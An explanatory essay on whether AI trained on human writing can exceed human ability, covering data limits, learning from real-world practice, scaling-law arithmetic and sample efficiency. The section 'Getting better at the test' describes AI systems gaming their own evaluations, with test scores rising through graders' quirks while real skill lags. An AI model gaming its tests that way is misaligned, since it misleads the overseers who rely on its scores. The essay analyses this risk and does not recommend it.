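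To see where a model's ability comes from, one could ask it directly how a news story will turn out, then ask it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If writing out the reasoning works much better, much of the model's ability probably consists of steps it learned from people. If asking directly works better, the model has learned something about the world that people don't usually put into words. Current models could well rely on both.

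Abreu and colleagues similarly tested how well their model could combine facts from different simulated experts. The model had learned nearly all of the single facts. It was right 34% of the time when it had to give the combined answer directly, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Its accuracy rose to more than 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first.

The direct score rose steadily as the researchers added examples of combined facts to the training data, but after 80,000 they had used all the examples that any single expert could supply. Rewording the single facts added only three percentage points to the score. So the model could go beyond what any of its sources knew, but there wasn't enough data to teach it to do so reliably.

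### Scattered errors and shared ones

A low temperature, which favours the most probable moves, let two of Zhang and colleagues' three chess models outplay the people they learned from. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the position described earlier, 40% of players find the best move and the rest are split evenly among six blunders. In a second position, 40% find the best move, 50% fall into the same trap and 10% play something else. The table shows how often a model that has learned these percentages will play the best move in each position.

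| Temperature | Errors scattered over six moves | Half the players share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful copy) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both positions, but at the lowest temperature the model is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. This is because averaging removes errors that vary from person to person but keeps the ones people share.

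Amateur chess seems to suit this method. Zhang and colleagues used a chess engine to evaluate the moves of the model that had learned from players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose the engine's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits their suggestion that weak players resemble stronger ones who make random errors. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single teacher in this way if the teacher knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. They also saw improvements at lower temperatures on a reading comprehension test.

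A model can avoid some shared errors by learning which writers to follow. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time about their own subject and 20% of the time about the other's, for an average of 55%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, even a model that faithfully copies that text will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time. If they write equal amounts on each subject, that falls to 55%.

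Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which faithfully copies two sources, a and b, can outperform both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is how well a source does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that comes from that source, and E is the average over all questions. The condition is that sources that know more about a question must tend to write more about it. In the experiments, models trained on text that met this condition became almost perfectly accurate, even though each of the many experts they learned from knew only 1% of the facts.

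None of this removes an error that every source shares. Nearly all European astronomers before Kepler built their theories of the planets out of circles, so a model that adopted the majority view in their writings would have used circles too. Brahe's journal made it possible to correct the error because it recorded where Mars had been, and a circle didn't fit those positions. The case against a ceiling is therefore stronger where human writing contains observations that people have not yet explained than where it contains only their opinions. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, the ability that matters most for going beyond what everyone believes.

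### Breadth, speed and copies

Another argument does not depend on AI having superhuman insight. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) conclude that training an AI only to imitate people would not keep it at a safe, human level, because it learns from almost everything people have written and can plan with more knowledge than any one person has. It can also use software tools, write new ones, search through far more possibilities than a person could, and carry out its plans quickly. Millions of copies can work together and exchange information much faster than people can speak or write.

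Speed and accuracy can make a machine better at a task than the people who built it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played much better than any of its programmers by doing some of the same things they tried to do, such as looking ahead at how the game might continue. Repeated attempts also help. Someone with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 1% chance of success in ten attempts. A machine that makes 5,000 independent attempts at the same odds has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The machine still has to recognise the right answer, which is much easier for a mathematical proof than for a business strategy.

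This is the most secure part of the case against a ceiling, because machines already have these advantages to some degree. It also fits Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with a large organisation of experts. But unlike a million different people, a million copies of one model have learned from the same data and tend to have the same blind spots, so a vote among them may only confirm a mistake. Developers can give the copies different instructions, tools and information, but this won't necessarily correct an error they all inherited from their training data.

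### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a more fundamental objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. They hypothesize that a model trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that the writing lacks. People arrived at ideas such as force and cause by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them over thousands of years. A model gets these concepts ready-made from the writing, and it might combine them with superhuman speed and memory but never add a new one.

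Lerchner, a co-author who formulated the hypothesis, bases it on a philosophical argument. He holds that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experience can connect physical reality to symbols in the first place. If so, the barrier wouldn't depend on model size or the amount of text. Someone who doesn't accept that premise can still think today's models are bad at forming concepts, but would have less reason to expect them to stay that way.

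Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models are, but with scientific knowledge that stops just before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person of that time could have done it either. Newton published his theory of gravitation in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, people developed new mathematics and made new measurements, including of a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. If the model failed, it would be hard to tell whether it lacked the ability to form concepts or just the observations that had prompted people to form them. A fairer test would be whether the model could take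 the next step, such as working out Kepler's ellipses from Brahe's records.

The model that Liu and colleagues limited to two positions came to represent force, though it had received only positions. This is a small piece of evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Lerchner could reply that the model didn't recognise this quantity as force or put it to any new use, and that the researchers identified it because they already had the concept.

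Recent mathematics is harder to interpret. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof by AI of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can speed up. People had stated the conjecture in human concepts, so proving it could count as mastery of an existing framework. Genewein and colleagues explain models' rapid progress on standard tests the same way. But the proof was new, and if recombining human ideas can settle questions that specialists could not, the barrier may still allow a great deal of superhuman work.

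Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier exists, and think large groups of AI systems might get round it if it does. To overcome it directly, AI might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and check them against the physical world, in which case the speed of its experiments would limit how fast it could learn.

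## The case that superintelligence must learn from practice in the world

Some people who take no position on the abstraction barrier expect a similar limit on the speed of learning. They argue that most skills take practice, and that in most fields the practice a machine would need to surpass human ability can't happen in a data centre.

This argument gives good reason to expect a delay, perhaps a long one in fields where results come slowly. Its best-known supporters don't use it to argue for a limit on how capable machines can become, and it supports that conclusion poorly.

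### From human data to experience

The best-known statement of this idea is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which divides recent AI into three periods. In the first, programs such as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against themselves and became better than any human. These methods did not carry over to real problems, which are open-ended and rarely have one exact score. In the second, developers trained models on human text, and the models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. In the third, agents would act in the world for months or years at a time and learn mainly from the results.

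What a system can learn depends on where its score comes from. If an expert rates an AI system's cake recipes by reading them, the system can never learn to make a good cake that the expert expects to be bad. If people instead bake the cake, eat it and report whether they liked it, the system can learn things the expert didn't know. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of score a grounded reward, and they think the world is full of them, from profits and exam results to resting heart rates. They warn that without such contact with reality, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments.

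"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that feedback can take a system beyond its human examples. But the proof checker is a computer program and AlphaProof practised entirely inside a data centre, so the example doesn't show that the feedback has to come from the outside world.

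Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data.

In a shorter version of the argument, superintelligence requires two things: exploration, or the freedom to try strategies that nobody has demonstrated, and ground-truth feedback, or a reliable way to find out whether they worked. Teaching a machine everything people know might bring it to human level, but nobody can teach it the things that would take it further. Supporters cite AlphaGo and AlphaFold as systems that had both exploration and feedback. AlphaGo did, but AlphaFold did little exploring, since it learned from existing measurements, as Kepler did from Brahe's. A capable machine could also replace some experiments with simulations based on known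 physics and chemistry. So machines probably won't need new experience until they are some way past the edge of human knowledge, and how far past will vary by field.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, uses the idea to argue against a popular forecast. In that forecast, AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster with little growth in hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Superintelligence in every field follows within a year or so, before most of the economy has adopted AI. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, and he expects superintelligence eventually, but he disputes that automating the research would quickly lead to it.

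He first claims that models become good at what they get to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which says that each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure in a leading model. If training on a few skills also improved the rest, developers would have little need to work this way. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, similarly argues that training a model to use Excel makes no sense if it will soon be able to learn Excel on the job. Developers' spending is only indirect evidence, though, because, as Patel concedes, it is also cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately.

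Reed also argues that AI companies lack the material for practice. A program's code is the work itself, so a model that predicts code is doing something close to programming. For most other jobs, the surviving text consists of descriptions, advice and commentary. Training on it is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the Internet had never existed, getting models to write code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are now in the position coding would have been in without the Internet.

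The usual answer to a shortage of training data is that future models will need far fewer examples. Reed replies that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so even a learner a thousand times as efficient would have nothing to learn from. This is an exaggeration, because company accounts, court records and medical case reports often include both what people did and how it turned out. A capable reader could learn a good deal about running a business from the records of ten thousand bankruptcies, even if nobody recorded the meetings that led to them. Reed's point holds better for skills that leave hardly any record, such as handling a tense negotiation.

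He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. To build a useful simulation of a task, the designer has to know what success looks like, and an AI system that has never done the task may not. His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets bring together knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. Whether customers will pay £40 for a new kind of product becomes a fact only when the product goes on sale, so a company can't collect it beforehand.

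Not knowing what customers will want limits what a simulation can contain, but human entrepreneurs have to guess too, so an AI system could beat them while still guessing wrong quite often. An isolated system would still lack the entrepreneurs' years of seeing how their earlier guesses turned out.

### Getting better at the test

A system shut in a data centre would have to rely on tests to measure its own improvement. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects this to happen to a system that improves itself against its own tests. Its scores would keep rising, and it would seem to be approaching superintelligence, while its ability outside the laboratory lagged behind. As evidence he cites SWE-bench, the set of programming tasks described earlier, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that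 the automatic graders accept.

Suppose a model's test score is the sum of its real skill and its luck with the test's quirks, and these vary independently and by the same amount. A developer tries 1,000 versions of the model and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, half of the winner's lead over the others will come from skill and half from luck. The developer will have made real progress but will overestimate it by a factor of two. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect stagnation only if exploiting the test's quirks is much easier than improving skill, which is more likely when developers reuse the same test for many rounds.

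Slow feedback makes tests harder to correct. If a proof checker takes ten seconds per attempt, a thousand checkers running at once would check 100 million attempts, as many proofs as AlphaProof generated, in less than 12 days. The results are almost always right, and the system can adjust itself thousands of times in that period.

Suppose a system writes business plans for small shops, and it takes six months to see whether a plan has raised profits. In ten years the system can go through 20 rounds of testing a plan and improving it. Each result is also unreliable, because a good plan can fail when a rival opens across the street. If the better of two plans succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the system must try each plan in nearly 400 shops to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. A company with access to 80,000 shops could make a hundred of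 these comparisons at once, each using almost 800 shops, but it would still have to wait six months before it could build on any of them.

Developers can look for earlier signs of success, such as first-week sales, but these may mislead. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. The drugs did suppress them, which looked like success, but patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo. Silver and Sutton also use drug trials as an example of slow feedback. A trial can't finish overnight even if AI designs the drug, and they suggest that such waits may be a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

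The need for practice in the world would probably slow progress least in AI research itself, because developers can watch their systems do that work all day and run most of the experiments on their own computers. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) reports that Reed thinks even this work involves skills that take real experience to learn, such as judging which research is worth pursuing or running a computing cluster the size of a small city.

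### Skills and ways of learning

In the most developed reply, Forethought agrees that a network trained in one field tends to do badly in another, but thinks critics confuse the network with the algorithm that trained it. A trained network's weights store particular skills, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into those weights. A network that AlphaZero has trained on chess is no good at Go, but the same algorithm can train from scratch on Go and master it too. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought's third example is human learning, which evolved for life on the savanna but which people now use to understand string theory.

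On this account, developers need to use the data centre to produce a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a person does. The system wouldn't need to know how to run a hospital in advance, because it could learn the work quickly once it got there. Developers could refine the algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software. They would keep whatever worked on both sets of tasks and check it on a few physical ones.

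There is independent evidence that a learning algorithm can be this general. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings and practises on imagined futures. With one set of settings, it beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The researchers note, however, that moving a typical reinforcement learning algorithm to a new field takes a lot of human expertise and experimentation.

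Forethought's distinction is correct, and it refutes the argument that AI must stay narrow because trained networks are narrow. It is a weaker argument against the need for practice. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go, but it had to play millions of new games to learn Go because none of its chess experience carried over. That was easy only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. The Transformer likewise had to be trained on images before it could learn about them. Forethought accepts that AI will still need real-world data to learn real-world tasks.

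Human learning also developed in the opposite order to the one Forethought proposes. Evolution tested it in the physical world, with death as the feedback, and it later turned out to work on abstract problems. Forethought plans to develop a learner mostly on digital problems and then take it into the physical world. That may well work, but humans are no precedent for it. Reed doubts that automated researchers could even tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

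Adding variety to simulated tasks may not be enough. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes experiments in Banyan, an environment that lets researchers control how much tasks differ. Agents that had trained on more varied tasks lost less performance when the tasks changed. Over a longer series of changes, however, a little variety helped the agents learn, but a lot hindered them. This result applies to present algorithms in one artificial environment, and Forethought expects AI researchers to find better algorithms.

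Patel finds that expectation very implausible. Human researchers have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and he doesn't see how automated researchers that lack a child's basic ability to learn would find it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people often build machines that can do what they can't. But the rest of Forethought's reply depends on the assumption he questions. If AI continues to learn as inefficiently as it does now, it will still need millions of examples of every job.

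Even the ideal learner would have to wait for results. According to Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less data than the self-driving company Waymo needed, so better algorithms could plausibly have saved Waymo years. They couldn't have done the same for a drug trial, because although a more efficient learner needs results from fewer patients, each patient still takes just as long to recover.

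### Collecting experience from workplaces

Forethought imagines AI companies gathering what such a learner needs by having 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. After four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of each job, several times as much as anyone gets in a career. A job that only one person does would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow that person as an apprentice does.

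The arithmetic is right, but 300 years of work recorded in four-month pieces is different from a long career. No recording would show a manager making a decision and then dealing with the results five years later, although some would show other people dealing with decisions made long before. The recordings would also show only what people already do. They could make AI as capable as good workers, and more capable than any single one by pooling what a thousand of them know. But the AI would have to do the job itself to discover methods that none of them use.

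People closer to the work doubt that the first four months would achieve much. Transformer asked Reed about a similar scheme that would put cameras on every employee of the chipmaker TSMC. He expected that it would take months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for leading AI developers, said that raw recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Video also misses much of what hands feel. In his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a glove that Meta designed to record touch and hand position as training data.

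To learn by doing a job, an AI system would have to keep what it learns from one day to the next. Researchers call this continual learning, and current models are poor at it. They can leave notes for their next session, but Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to a line of students learning the saxophone, each of whom plays once and writes advice for the next. However long the line, no student will play well at the first attempt. Others expect an easier solution. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that models with longer inputs and better ways to look things up will eventually seem to learn continually, though perhaps without becoming superintelligent. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is less difficult than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas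 predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, *8 Predictions* still described continual learning as something to come.

If it does come, thousands of copies could work in different firms and pool what they learned. Patel thinks this will be the main source of progress beyond human-level AI, but with diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

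Firms may also refuse to share their data. Forethought considers this a more serious problem than recording, because private data keeps many companies' competitors from catching up. An AI company could offer a firm more for its data than the firm expected to earn from it, or train a model that only that firm may use. Some developers already take a similar approach. Clark reports that Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million, wants to make models that keep learning from one organisation's data. Exclusive models would protect each firm's secrets, but the AI would learn more slowly than if all the firms pooled their data.

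Firms might turn down even a generous offer for their data. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry where Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4 because it is now the scarce one. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. So no pair wants to sell without the third, and when all three sell, each could earn more by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. AI companies could also pressure firms, for instance by keeping their best models from customers who won't share data, as Dwarkesh Podcast suggests.

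Forethought guesses that within a year of a software intelligence explosion, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries, where firms that hold back may lose customers to rivals. According to Transformer, sceptics expect the steps to world-changing AI to take longer, perhaps five years or even 20 or more. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has yet tried to train a model on a thousand recorded careers.

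## How much demanding data there is and how well models use it

Developers may be close to using all the ordinary human text there is. Expert work is a small part of that text, and models train on tens of thousands of times as much language as a person encounters while growing up. Demanding text is therefore scarce for models that learn the way today's do, but it is much less clear that progress depends on paying human experts to produce more.

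### The stock of human text

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its June 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public text written by humans is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

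The date when the stock of text runs out depends partly on the size of the models that developers train. For a fixed amount of computing power, training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the lowest error. Many developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than that, because a smaller model takes less computing power to run. Overtraining uses up text faster. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025.

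Earlier forecasts put the shortage sooner. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported a Stanford study's estimate that AI companies could run out within months. AI kept improving, partly because the first estimates of the stock were too low. The 2022 forecast assumed about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. They also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which multiplied it by another two to five. Developers meanwhile put more of their effort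 into reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

There are signs that pre-training ran into difficulty. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reports of disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, which most people blamed on a shortage of decent text. It adds that the public evidence fits equally well with another explanation, that more text of the same quality may not help much. Outsiders can't easily tell how much text is left, since OpenAI discloses only that GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. According to Semafor, training collections were tripling every year while the web grew by about 7% a year. A collection of 10 trillion tokens that tripled every year would pass 300 trillion in just over three years.

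New web pages are also a less reliable source of human writing than old ones. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a finding that 74% of newly published pages contain some AI-generated material.

There is no settled figure for how much of the available data is expert work. The *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) collection, 24 trillion tokens of web text sorted by subject and quality, could help estimate it. Its labels, which *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) explains, include how many steps of thinking a page requires and how much education it assumes.

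Scholarly papers give a rough idea of how much demanding text exists. In 2014, Khabsa and Giles estimated that the web held at least 114 million scholarly documents in English. If the average document has 8,000 tokens, the total is about 0.9 trillion tokens, or 0.3% of the stock Epoch AI estimated. This total excludes books, program code and everything published since 2014, but it includes many routine papers. Papers also tend to present the finished argument and omit the failed attempts, so they show less of the author's thinking than their length suggests.

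### What a larger model can make up for

When text is short, developers can train a larger model on what they have. A scaling law shows how far this can go. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published a formula that fitted the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formula divides the loss into three parts:

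- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text. It is 1.69, and it reflects the unpredictability of the text itself.
- A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, where N is the number of parameters, A is 406.4 and α is 0.34. Doubling the size of the model reduces this part by about 21%.
- B/D^β is the error due to limited text, where D is the number of tokens, B is 410.7 and β is 0.28. Doubling the text reduces this part by about 18%.

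The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, and to three imaginary models of unlimited size.

| Model size | Tokens of text | Error from size | Error from text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 300 trillion | 0 | 0.036 | 1.73 |
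| Unlimited | 200 million | 0 | 1.946 | 3.64 |

Losses of 1.94 and 3.64 correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7 and about 38 equally likely tokens, respectively. The last row has roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up, and even unlimited model size does not come close to making up for so little text.

The formula also shows exactly how much text a larger model can save. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss possible for the computing power spent on training it. That computing power is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to read 1% less text. This lowers the size term by α% of its value and raises the text term by β% of its value. At the optimum the two changes cancel out:

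α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the text term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reads D′ tokens, it reaches the same loss as the compute-optimal model when

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β,

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less text. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors reported errors in the original fit and published corrected values of E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the model needs about 7 times less text.

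If developers use all 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging their models, they will at best match a compute-optimal model trained on 8.5 times as much text. Training that model would take about 50 times as much computing power as training the compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI similarly finds that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off. This is a strict cap, but it applies only to learning by predicting a fixed stock of text, with learning algorithms like today's.

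It is also a cap on how well a model predicts, which is a poor measure of intelligence. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models. An important new ability may barely change the average loss, as in the example of Brahe's journals. The formula also counts every token equally, whether it comes from a proof or a chat message. Changing the mix of training text can change the formula's constants, and a model with a slightly higher loss on ordinary text could be much better at mathematics.

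### How much less people need

People learn to speak, reason and hold a job from a tiny fraction of the text that a model is trained on. Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have made little clear progress in sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers train them on more and better data.

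Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, close to a million times as many. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a higher estimate of human experience, 350 million words by college age, which would cut these ratios by more than half but still leave a gap of at least 20,000-fold.

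Models also need more practice at each task than people do. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times.

One objection is that evolution has already done most of our training. Patel replies that the human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained model, which takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning, including what the brain optimises for, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He adds that evolution can't explain why a model already trained on trillions of tokens still needs so many examples of each new skill, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

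*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference disappears in a fair comparison. People bring useful expectations to a new task, whether inherited or learned. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), players finished a simple video game in under 2 minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Training gives a model a similar advantage, and it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt.

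People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting all of this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born blind or deaf are generally as intelligent as anyone else, so he doubts that the extra data explains much. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. It adds that a comparison that counts what people see should also count the images that models train on.

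The brain's size is a third possible explanation. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters. Patel answers that, according to the scaling law, even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs only about tenfold.

That figure is right for a compute-optimal model, but leading models are heavily overtrained. They are small for the amount of text they are trained on, so they would gain more from extra size. With the original constants, an infinitely large model would need about 34 times less text to match a model overtrained tenfold, and about 200 times less to match one overtrained a hundredfold. Even the larger saving is too small to explain a gap of 20,000 times or more.

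A 200-fold saving could, however, explain most of a smaller gap. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens through all the senses and a model reads 100 trillion, the gap is 1,000-fold, and the saving would reduce it to fivefold. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether sensory experience should count. Evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that most of that experience should not, at least for general intelligence.

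Some systems already learn quickly by spending more computing power on each experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of the game and revisits its past play. On a standard set of Atari video games, its average score exceeded the human benchmark after the equivalent of two hours of play, though it still did badly at some games that require long exploration. Byrnes replies that imagined practice is still practice. He proposes a more direct test of whether an algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He says no existing algorithm could, and thinks that if one could, developers of self-driving cars would have taken that much easier route.

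Patel accepts that the gap may not matter much for common jobs, because developers can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of uses. It matters much more for rare and difficult work, where there may be too few examples to train models so inefficiently. The 0.9 trillion tokens of scholarly documents contain about 4,500 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. A learner as efficient as a person would have more than enough expert text to study, although none of it would show how to think better than the best experts.

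### Better data or better algorithms

Researchers often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", meaning anything that lets a model reach the same ability with less computing power. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the second label is misleading because much of the improvement comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which is far better than Meta's older model Llama 2 despite having almost the same design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in the standard tests. Beren says he is relying mainly on experience, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data accounts for the improvement.

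Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, later ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a public "recipe" (a model design and its training settings). They trained small models on different combinations of text and recipe and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

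The experiment probably overstates how much data matters for leading models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 30,000 times as much computing power as the experiment's largest runs. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk data, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Patel and Han also point out that many advances in model design were meant to stop large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show.

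Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer another explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a survey of other work, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. Much of the rest came from algorithms that help more as models grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from their results. An older kind of network needed 6 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss in a very small run, and 26 times as much in a run 30 times as large.

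Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error, not test scores, so their experiments could hardly have detected the benefits of text chosen to teach particular skills. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right but isn't convinced that either fits the numbers. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, which better data explains more easily.

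Much of the progress may have come from better data that didn't depend on human experts. The collections that Patel and Han tested are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The best one uses a program to predict which pages will improve a model. Researchers can develop such a filter by running experiments, without hiring experts in fields like chemistry or law. But filtering can't deliver large gains forever, because it only selects from a finite stock of pages.

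### What experts contribute

Patel thinks human experts remain essential. In his August 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he argues that a large industry has recorded expert judgment in worked examples and RL environments, and that this is a big part of why models have improved so much since GPT-3. In his essay he describes job advertisements seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

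Greenblatt, his guest and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that data has improved but thinks increased spending on experts made little difference. He estimates that if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on data made by human experts, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so a year's progress would take less than 16 months.

He gives several reasons. AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and AI systems now do much of the building. Most human labelling requires sound judgment rather than more expertise than the model has. Anthropic doesn't seem to employ many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics and security.

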